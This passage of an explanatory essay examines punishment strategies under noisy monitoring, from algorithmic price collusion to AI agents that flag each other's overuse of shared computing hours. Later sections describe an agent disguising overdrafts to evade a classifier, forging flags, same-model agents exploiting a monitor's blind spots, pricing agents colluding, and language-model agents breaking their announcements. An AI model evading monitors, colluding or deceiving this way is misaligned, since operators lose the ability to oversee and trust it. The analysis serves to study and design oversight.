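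| Before | 87.5 | 87.5 | 125 | 10,938 |
| Deviation | 87.5 | 100 | 112.5 | 11,250 |
| 1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 115 | 10,638 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 117 | 10,706 |
| 3 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 118.6 | 10,757 |

The price shortfall shrinks by a fifth each period, so the punishment becomes milder. Firm B gains about 310 from its deviation and loses more than 500 over the next two periods. The firms can tell from the size of the shortfall how far the punishment has gone, so they do not need a clock to track it.

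Low demand triggers the same response as a deviation. If both firms produce 87.5 when demand is 290, the price is 115, and under this rule both produce 91.5 in the next period even though neither deviated. False punishment is therefore frequent but mild. When demand varied more widely, the programs barely reacted to changes among high prices and increased their output only after low prices. This is closer to David Pearce's advice to punish after a small and informative range of signals.

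Calvano and colleagues argue, as Green and Porter did, that the firms have to react to bad demand because otherwise a firm could cheat and the low price would be put down to demand. The argument is weaker in their baseline market than in Green and Porter's model. If both firms complied with an output of 87.5 each, which would give them roughly the average profit gain, the price would be either 115 or 135. A cheat would have to produce 107.5 to make good demand look like bad demand, and the maximum is 105. Any overproduction would therefore lead to a price that could not occur if both firms complied, as in Kosenok's model. Firms could use this fact to avoid false punishment at that output, but the programs' smooth response doesn't use it.

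Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found pricing programs that end their punishments abruptly. The firms in his study see each other's past prices and know the current state of demand. After one undercuts the other, both charge low prices for several periods until they reach what Ye calls a "restart point", a particular combination of low prices after which both return directly to the high price. Restart points, too, remove the need to count punishment periods, since each firm needs to remember only the last pair of prices.

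### An audit of the punishment

If a rival responds to an undercut by lowering its own price, and both prices then recover, the rival appears to be enforcing an agreement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this interpretation on an earlier experiment by Calvano's team, in which firms choose among 15 prices and see each other's past prices exactly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, then turned off learning and random choices. After that, the pairs on average charged prices two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

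The results showed the original pattern. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs. The old prices returned in 98 per cent of pairs, and the undercut lost money in 92 per cent.

But a forced price *rise* had much the same effect. When one program raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own price in 960 pairs, on average almost to the competitive level. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern in the same market. A cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging too much, so the price cuts are weak evidence of enforcement. The recovery afterwards is weak evidence too. In 914 pairs, the two frozen tables lead to the same price or cycle of prices from every starting point, so prices would return there after any disturbance.

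When the researchers also paired programs with partners from other training runs, the gap between the average price and the competitive price fell by 80 per cent. In another test, they matched each program with a grim-trigger opponent that would charge the cooperative price for as long as the program did. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs undercut this opponent and permanently lost its cooperation.

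Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable way to play against each frozen partner. It raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. This is consistent with the losses from undercutting once, because in that test the program returns to its old strategy afterwards, while the best plan accounts for the partner's reactions in every later period and may keep deviating. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

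### Is it punishment?

Some of this evidence is compatible with a trigger strategy, which can respond to any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards, even if human cartels don't behave that way. The failure of programs paired across different training runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have learned incompatible triggers, like the two firms in Farrell's example.

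The 17.5 per cent gain is harder to reconcile with deterrence, which requires that no deviation be profitable. Here one usually is. Prices could still stay high because a real competitor would not know its rival's full table and might not find the profitable deviation, but the reason would then be ignorance rather than fear of retaliation. The gain shrinks with longer training. It averaged 10.4 per cent in five pairs that the researchers trained until their strategies were stable, though five pairs are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear.

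Other research supports each side. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Q-learning produces a rule that punishes deviations and can return to the monopoly price, much like a rule a firm might program by hand. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Possnig that another kind of learning algorithm, in a repeated Cournot market, has a positive probability of reaching a collusive equilibrium if it uses more information than the last price. But the paper also describes how high prices can persist through incomplete learning. A seller revises its estimate of what a price would earn only when it charges that price, so a mistakenly low estimate can last indefinitely.

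The audit's programs saw prices exactly, so applying its results to Green and Porter's market is an inference. There are reasons to expect the punishment interpretation to fit better there. On average, Calvano and colleagues' programs produced less after a high price, so a rival that raised the price by cutting its output would probably not have set off a price war. Random demand also keeps producing low prices after the programs stop experimenting, so they keep getting practice at responding to low prices. In the audit, by contrast, the programs gradually stopped encountering most of the situations in their tables.

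Neither point is decisive. An average over 1,000 sessions can look smooth even if the individual strategies are erratic, as they were in the audit. And Calvano and colleagues tested the response to a single forced deviation but did not calculate the best deviation. The programs with exact information failed when they were tested against the best deviation.

### When noise replaces punishment with a learning error

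*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides more direct evidence on noisy markets. In its simulations, two Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth and trade it alongside others whose orders are random. If the informed traders trade heavily, the price moves towards the asset's true value and their profits shrink, so colluding means trading less. Neither informed trader sees the other's orders, but both see the last price and what the asset turned out to be worth.

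The traders earned more than competitive profits whether random orders were small or a thousand times larger, but for different reasons.

The programs learned something close to Green and Porter's strategy when there was little noise and enough investors traded on price alone. They mostly traded cautiously, but when the price moved sharply with the asset's value, they traded heavily for a while before becoming cautious again. Random orders can cause such a move, so some of these punishments occur when no program has deviated.

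With a lot of noise, the price revealed too little about the other trader, and this pattern broke down. Profits stayed high because of a bias in how the programs learn:

1. Heavy trading exposes a program to large random gains and losses.
2. After a large loss, the program lowers its estimate of what heavy trading earns and stops choosing it. The estimate then stays too low.
3. After a large gain, the program raises its estimate and trades heavily again, which gives it the experience to correct the mistake.
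4. Only the pessimistic errors last, so both programs end up trading cautiously.

Each program benefits from the other's mistake, and neither is deterring anything. Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

Collusion based on a price trigger weakens when there is more noise or when the programs discount future profits more heavily, whereas collusion based on the learning bias strengthens with noise and depends little on the discount factor. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the profit gain fell from 76 to 72 per cent as demand became more variable. This fits the trigger explanation better, though a comparison of two markets is weak evidence.

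Both results may depend on Q-learning. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, studied mainly simpler algorithms that track how much each price has earned without reacting to rivals' actions. Most of them converged to competitive prices or close to them. High prices lasted only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and quickly disappeared when sellers used different ones. Bichler and colleagues also point out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software.

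### When only one algorithm knows the state of demand

In one case in Ye's experiments, both firms see each other's past prices perfectly, but only one knows whether demand is currently high or low. The table shows each firm's expected profit under the most common pricing pattern.

| Who sees current demand | δ = 0.76 | δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 3.38 | 6.92 |
| Neither firm | 3.63 | 7.02 |
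| Only one firm | 1.92 | 6.63 |

At the lower discount factor, both firms earn 43 per cent less when only one is informed than when both are, and the informed firm gets no advantage from knowing more.

When both firms are informed and moderately patient, they usually charge less in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted, with an average price of about 1.05 when demand is high and 2.11 when it is low. Ye's explanation is that a firm that can't see demand can't tell such a price cut from a deviation, so it responds with low prices of its own. The informed firm then does better to charge the same price in every period, and both firms end up charging a low price. At a discount factor of 0.96 the loss is only 4 per cent, because patient firms mostly charge a constant price anyway, so there are few price cuts to misread.

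This kind of false punishment occurs when the uninformed firm sees the price correctly but lacks the information about demand that would explain it. Giving both firms that information, or neither, would help, but more accurate price data would not.

Ye infers the misreading from the prices the firms settle on and does not trace individual price wars. The explanation also has a problem. When both firms were informed at the lower discount factor, a single undercut was profitable about 55 per cent of the time, so the threat of retaliation can't have kept their prices up. The uninformed firm's reaction may still have lowered prices, but part of the loss could come from the difficulty of coordinating when the two firms' tables distinguish different situations.

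### Agents that judge a partner by their own rewards

A designer can also build the trigger into an agent instead of having the agent learn it. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) does this for agents that cannot see what their partners do. In the paper's game *Fishery*, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point, or 3 if they survive the swim to the other side. Each agent should leave the young fish for its partner, but is tempted to catch them all.

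The designers first train two policies, a selfish one that maximizes the agent's own reward and a cooperative one that maximizes the players' combined reward. They simulate many games to find what the agent would earn with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one. During play, the agent compares its total reward so far with a threshold. It follows the cooperative policy when its reward is above the threshold and the selfish policy when it is below.

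In one illustration, the designers set the threshold slightly below the level that 90 per cent of cooperative games exceed, so at any given moment fewer than about one cooperative game in ten would look like defection. With a higher threshold, the algorithm catches defectors sooner but punishes more cooperative partners who were unlucky.

The agent is much like Stigler's firm, which sees only its own sales. But the problem that undermines grim trigger under private monitoring doesn't arise, because the agent follows its rule regardless of whether punishment is worthwhile. A false punishment can also correct itself. If the partner keeps cooperating, the agent earns more by acting selfishly, which brings its total back above the threshold, and it starts cooperating again. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

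The rule uses the total since the start of the game, so, like the anytime-valid test, it is weak against a partner that cheats after building up a good record. Rare, large losses cause a more serious problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a version of the video game *Pong* in which a player that scores gains 1 point and its partner loses 2. A partner that cooperated with their agent earned 3.3 points more than one that defected. They then changed the loss to a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 points, which still averages 2 points. In games of 1,000 steps, a defecting partner now earned 5.7 points more than a cooperating one, because the agent often detected the defection too late.

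In the second version, cooperating with an agent that judged each action by its expected consequences still earned 2.5 points more than defecting. But such an agent has to see its partner's actions and predict their effects, which is impossible in *Fishery*. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with a person who chooses between two dice to divide some money, one of which usually gives a fair split. Their agent would blame someone who chose that die but rolled an unfair split. They note that people do much the same in experiments.

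Later algorithms are designed to recover information missing from the rewards. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reverses a move. They estimate whether an observed defection was intended while also learning how the partner tends to respond. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, forgives defections at the same rate whatever their likely cause. Estimating intent is useful only if some partners defect deliberately, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

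The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) have the opposite problem from those in *Fishery*. They see what others do but not what others earn, so they estimate others' rewards from their own. This can mislead them when others value the same outcome differently, one of the conditions the study examines.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains a separate network to recognize defection. The network gives each action another agent could take a probability that reflects how much the action would harm the observer. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above the average for all the available actions, which is 20 per cent when there are five actions. Since the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, at least one action must be above the average unless all are exactly equal. The network will therefore class some action as a defection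 even when none of them would cause much harm.

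## What the models imply for AI agents that detect defection with error

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, run jobs for different teams on the same computer cluster. They have agreed that each will use at most half of the day's computing hours. Neither can read the other's job records, so each uses a classifier that examines traffic on the cluster and flags days when the other seems to have exceeded its half. Each classifier flags 5 per cent of the days when the other agent complied and 90 per cent of the days when it did not. The temptation is again 0.5.

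The argument for a trigger strategy goes like this:

1. Overdrawing pays today, and nobody outside the arrangement will stop it.
2. The agents can make it unprofitable by agreeing that, after a flag on either of them, both will abandon the limit for a while.
3. If the classifiers err independently, at least one flag appears on 9.75 per cent of days when both agents comply and on 90.5 per cent of days when one overdraws. The likelihood ratio is about 9, far above the 1.5 that this temptation requires.
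4. A punishment that costs each agent 0.62 of a day's cooperation is then enough to deter overdrawing, and false alarms take away only about 6 per cent of the value of cooperation.
5. So both agents should adopt the strategy.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on five premises:

- The agents know the error rates, and the rates don't change.
- Both agents see the same flags, or can compare records.
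- Each agent knows the rule and responds to incentives.
- Each carries out the punishment even when it believes that the other complied.
- Neither can hide an overdraft from the classifier or forge a flag.

### When the error rates change

Suppose a rush of deadlines makes the cluster's traffic harder to read, and each classifier's false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Compliant agents now see a flag on 36 per cent of days, so they punish each other nearly four times as often as before. But overdrawing now raises the chance of a flag by 56 percentage points instead of 81. The punishment no longer deters overdrawing, because an agent that overdraws expects to gain 0.5 and lose only 0.35.

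They can allow for this by making the punishment harsher than it needs to be. Doubling the punishment still deters defection at the higher false-alarm rate, but it lowers their average payoff in ordinary months from 0.94 to 0.88.

Measuring the error rates is slow because it requires knowing on which days the agents really complied. The cluster's operator could release the true records for randomly chosen days. Over 100 compliant days, a classifier with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will usually raise between one and nine false alarms, and one with a 10 per cent rate will usually raise between four and 16. Because these ranges overlap, telling the two classifiers apart reliably takes several hundred days, and by then the agents may be running different jobs. Simulated days are quicker to check, but they help only if they resemble real ones.

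Capitaine and colleagues' sequential tests avoid this problem because everyone in their model knows how a compliant party behaves. It chooses actions at random with agreed probabilities. Nobody has such exact knowledge of a compliant AI agent's traffic.

A classifier can also measure the wrong thing. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents announced their moves before making them. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Agents running Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements 98 per cent of the time, by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which is the cooperative choice. A classifier that counted broken announcements as defection would have flagged almost all of this cooperation.

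### Flags that only one agent sees

If A doesn't share its flags with B, B can't tell a punishment from an overdraft. A therefore does better to ignore a flag, and the strategy fails, as grim trigger did when each party had its own signal.

The agents could use a shared log of flags to start and end each punishment together. But an agent that reports a defection also suffers from the punishment, so it may choose not to report it. It would be safer for the operator to run both classifiers and post the results.

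The log should probably contain reasons as well as flags. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that meet once and decide whether to help each other at a cost to themselves. Only the recipient sees what the other agent did, and it then posts a message for everyone else. Without messages, six of the eight language models tested never cooperated. With messages, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, depending on the model. When a 1 or a 0 replaced the written messages, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed which number meant good conduct. Even then, several models did worse than with words.

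Seeing only total output may also not be enough for AI agents to cooperate. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language-model agents in a Cournot market cooperated when they could see each firm's output. When several agents saw only the sum of all outputs, they played erratically, even though each agent's profit depended only on its own output and that sum. The firms in Green and Porter's model rely on the same kind of aggregate information.

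Agents built on different models may also read the log differently. In mixed groups of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. These announcements concerned an agent's own plans, so extending the finding to reports about other agents is an inference. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) supports that inference with evidence from pricing. Two patient language-model agents kept prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level, but prices stayed near that level when language-model agents were paired with Q-learning programs, which couldn't interpret the pricing patterns meant to signal cooperation.

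### Does the other agent respond to the threat?

If B follows a fixed schedule that its team wrote months ago, A's threats can't change what B does. Every punishment is wasted if the schedule stays within the limit. If the schedule exceeds the limit, A may still want to protect its own share, even though this won't deter B.

Language models do respond to the prospect of future rounds, at least in simple games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent to maximize its own points and compared several ways of supporting cooperation:

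- Under repetition, the same agents met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record, in one version with the records of that partner's earlier partners too.
- Under mediation, agents could let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that all of them knew.
- Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

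Each score below is an average across the four games. A score of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
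| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation barely changed when the researchers varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. This is only weak evidence that the models ignore the future. With these payoffs the temptation is 1, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.5, and all the values tested were above that. Zhu and colleagues provide a better test. In their study, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly defected when the number of rounds was fixed in advance, and generally cooperated more as the discount factor rose.

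Threats can influence language models in markets too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that pricing agents charged significantly more after researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning.

Other experiments found a weaker response. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) matched small open-weight models with opponents programmed to be generous or exploitative. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, while reasoning models gave too much weight to the current round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish each other in a game about contributing to a shared pool. The option slightly lowered the agents' contributions, whereas it sustained contributions among people. The punishment an agent received in one round also barely correlated with the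 punishment it imposed in the next. The paper treats these results as secondary observations that need replication.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) offers an explanation for the short-sighted cases. An agent that only predicts the other player's next move and picks the best reply will end up in an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, it has to consider how its move will affect later rounds. Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B fit this account.

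So A's team shouldn't assume that B will understand the threat. It can state in B's instructions the rule and that the arrangement will continue. Jung and colleagues found that a brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate. The team can also vary the size of the punishment in a trial and check whether B's behaviour changes. It should repeat the trial with different wordings, because *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns against relying on results from a single prompt.

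### Carrying out the punishment, and ending it

If both agents know that overdrawing isn't worthwhile, A has strong reason to think a new flag is a false alarm. Under the rule, A must still punish because, as Green and Porter argue, an exception for innocence would apply to every flag. An agent that judges each flag on its merits may well be persuaded to make the exception, and B's team can predict this.

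Experiments so far mostly show how language models behave after a real defection. In Yao and colleagues' Cournot market, two Gemini agents had each settled on an output of 3.75. The researchers then raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable one-time deviation, and the other agent responded by producing 5.0, the Cournot level. In the next round they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75. By the paper's profit formula, deviating against a compliant rival earns a firm about 3.5 in extra profit, while the cut to 2.5 costs it 6.25.

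That is close to how punishment is supposed to work, but it was a single demonstration. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues published for their other game instructs agents to punish exploitation in the next round. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, their retaliation shows that they can follow a trigger strategy, but not that they would choose one on their own.

Agents also have to stop punishing on time. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They tested seven models in four games and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past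 rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

The content of the record mattered more than its length. In another of the games, the agents cooperated much more when 78 of the 80 rounds in the record were replaced with invented cooperation. Explicit reasoning often reduced cooperation, because the agents spent more of it listing past defections. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time when it gave only its decision and 7 per cent when it first wrote out its reasoning.

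The records of real rounds were accurate, so these results don't show how agents treat false accusations. But a false flag would stay in A's record just as a real defection does. The log could delete flags once the punishment for them is over. Deleting them would conflict with reviewing many signals before punishing, unless the operator keeps the count and shows the agents only the result.

Fine-tuning can also make agents more cooperative. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, its cooperation rate with 80-round records rose to nearly 100 per cent in three of the four games. But both players had the same training, so these rates don't show whether the model would still punish a partner that kept defecting.

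An apology might not be enough to let a wrongly accused agent carry on. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told agents the result of a round, let both of them apologize and then asked for their next moves. The table covers cases in which the agent had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologized. Each model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
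|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Whether an apology was evidence of defection depended on the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely apologized unless they had defected, but Mistral Large 3 nearly always apologized after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 such trials without earlier history, both agents apologized and then both defected. If B ran on a model like Mistral Large 3, an agent that treated B's apology as a confession could prolong a dispute that began with a false alarm.

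A more reliable solution is to let a fixed program decide whether to punish, instead of an agent that might reconsider. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote complete strategies, which the researchers turned into computer programs. Users can inspect such a program before they deploy it, and it will punish after a flag regardless of whether anyone believes the other agent defected.

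The mediators and contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested have a similar advantage, because an agent commits before it knows what will happen. But those contracts depended on actions that everyone saw correctly. In the budget case, a contract would have to depend on flags, and if it deterred overdrafts, every payment would come from an agent that had complied.

### Hidden overdrafts and forged flags

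Suppose B learns to disguise some of its overdrafts as ordinary traffic, so that the classifier flags them no more often than compliant days. If the disguise works at random half the time, the agents can still deter overdrawing by doubling the punishment, and their average payoff falls to 0.88. But if B can tell in advance which overdrafts the classifier will miss, it can overdraw only on those days, and no punishment is long enough to deter it.

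The agents need to know the classifier's error rates but not its code, and keeping the code secret makes it harder for B to practise against it. Random audits of the true records are a stronger defence. If the operator audits one day in 50 and the records are exact, a penalty worth 25 days' cooperation deters even a perfectly disguised overdraft and never falls on a compliant agent.

An agent has a reason to forge flags if it gains when the other is punished. The agents could avoid wasting computing time if the agent flagged by the classifier transferred some hours to the other. A transfer worth 0.59 of a day's cooperation would deter overdrawing and leave both agents with the full payoff of 1 on average. But A would then gain 0.59 from every flag it forged against B. The operator can prevent this gain by keeping the hours itself, though the agents then lose them.

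Even so, an outsider could forge flags to break up the arrangement, much as a cyberattacker may impersonate someone else. Agents can partly defend themselves by checking reports against what they have seen. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than those two.

### Two agents built on the same model

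Suppose the operator has a second classifier check every flag. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, both will wrongly flag a compliant agent on only 0.25 per cent of days and both will catch 81 per cent of overdrafts, which raises the likelihood ratio from 18 to 324. If it is a copy of the first and sees the same data, it makes the same mistakes, and the ratio stays at 18. If the correlation between the two classifiers' errors is 0.5, both wrongly flag a compliant agent on 2.6 per cent of days, about ten times as often as independent classifiers would.

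Shared errors do make it easier for A and B to punish together without a shared log, because their signals are correlated. Copies of the same model are therefore better at coordinating punishment than at corroborating each other's observations. They may also be poor at monitoring each other, because an agent built on the same model as the classifier may have a good idea of what the classifier will miss. None of the experiments described here tested this.

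Similar reasoning can backfire even when the errors are independent. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* tested learning agents (not language models) that judge whether an observed defection was deliberate. When 5 per cent of moves were randomly reversed, two such agents playing each other cooperated more than simpler agents that ignored intentions. Between 10 and 15 per cent, their cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds, and they scored worse than the simpler agents. This collapse did not occur when they played against tit-for-tat.

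The collapse happens because each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate for several rounds in a row. If it puts the chance at 90 per cent a round, the chance for seven rounds is only 48 per cent, so hostility seems the more likely explanation for a defection. The agent retaliates, and its partner, which reasons in the same way, takes this as evidence of hostility.

### When some agents really do overdraw

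In the standard theory nobody overdraws, so every flag is a false alarm. A cluster shared by many agents from different developers will probably include some that overdraw because of bad instructions or deliberate design. The probability that a flag is correct then depends on how common these agents are.

| Agents that overdraw | Chance that a flagged agent overdrew |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% |
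| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

These figures assume a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 90 per cent detection rate. In the second row, 10,000 checks would include 100 of agents that overdrew and 9,900 of agents that complied. The classifier would correctly flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900, so about 15 per cent of the 585 flags would be correct.

Punishing only when guilt is more likely than not undermines deterrence once deterrence has made overdrafts rare. With this classifier, a single flag meets that standard only if more than one agent in 19 overdraws. When overdrafts are rarer than that, nobody acts on a single flag, so an agent can overdraw once without risk. Baliga and colleagues' defender has the same problem when it decides only after the event whether to retaliate.

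The operator can avoid this by separating two purposes of punishment. A small automatic penalty after every flag keeps overdrawing unprofitable, and it has to apply regardless of whether anyone believes the agent is guilty. Excluding an agent from the cluster protects the others from a persistent overdrawer, so it should depend on how likely the agent is to be one. If 1 per cent of agents overdraw every day and the rest never do, two independent flags in a row raise the probability of guilt from 1 per cent to 77 per cent, and three raise it to 98 per cent. But if the classifier regularly misreads an honest agent's ordinary jobs, further flags repeat the same mistake and add little evidence.

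### Experiments in which agents could be misled

Tewolde, Yao and their colleagues gave agents accurate information about past moves, although Yao's agents sometimes saw only totals. Kang did the same and added noise only to payoffs. Liu and colleagues also gave agents accurate records, except in the test where they invented cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues made up the earlier round but gave both agents the same account of it. In some other studies, errors did affect what agents learned about each other. For example, *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies a game in which agents read public reports of earlier moves and some agents are corrupted.

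| Study | Players | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight language models | Messages about moves could be false |
| *Be Careful Who You Trust* | Language models | Corrupted public reports |
| Willis and colleagues | Programs based on strategies by two language models | Chance reversed 10% of moves |
| *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* | Other learning agents | Chance reversed up to 25% of moves |

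None of these studies gave language-model agents a classifier with a known false-alarm rate, so the budget case remains a theoretical example. Willis and colleagues' experiment shows most directly how much accidents reduce payoffs. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, wrote strategies for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives 3 a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Willis and colleagues then ran matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without reversed moves. The reversals were errors of action, as in the Harvard experiment.

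With the basic prompt, the strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote to be cooperative averaged 3.00 against each other without noise and 2.62 with it. Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two players who always tried to cooperate would have averaged 2.89 under the same noise, so most of the loss came from retaliation rather than the accidents themselves. Claude's strategies lost less to noise when the prompt had it plan for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapt that plan to the game. Their average fell from 2.64 to 2.51.

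Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones. Noise generally made aggressive strategies more likely to take over. In populations that began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players using Claude's basic strategies, aggressive strategies took over in 15 per cent of runs with noise and 4 per cent without. The researchers suggest that noise hides aggression, because players have less reason to retaliate against a defection that might be an accident.
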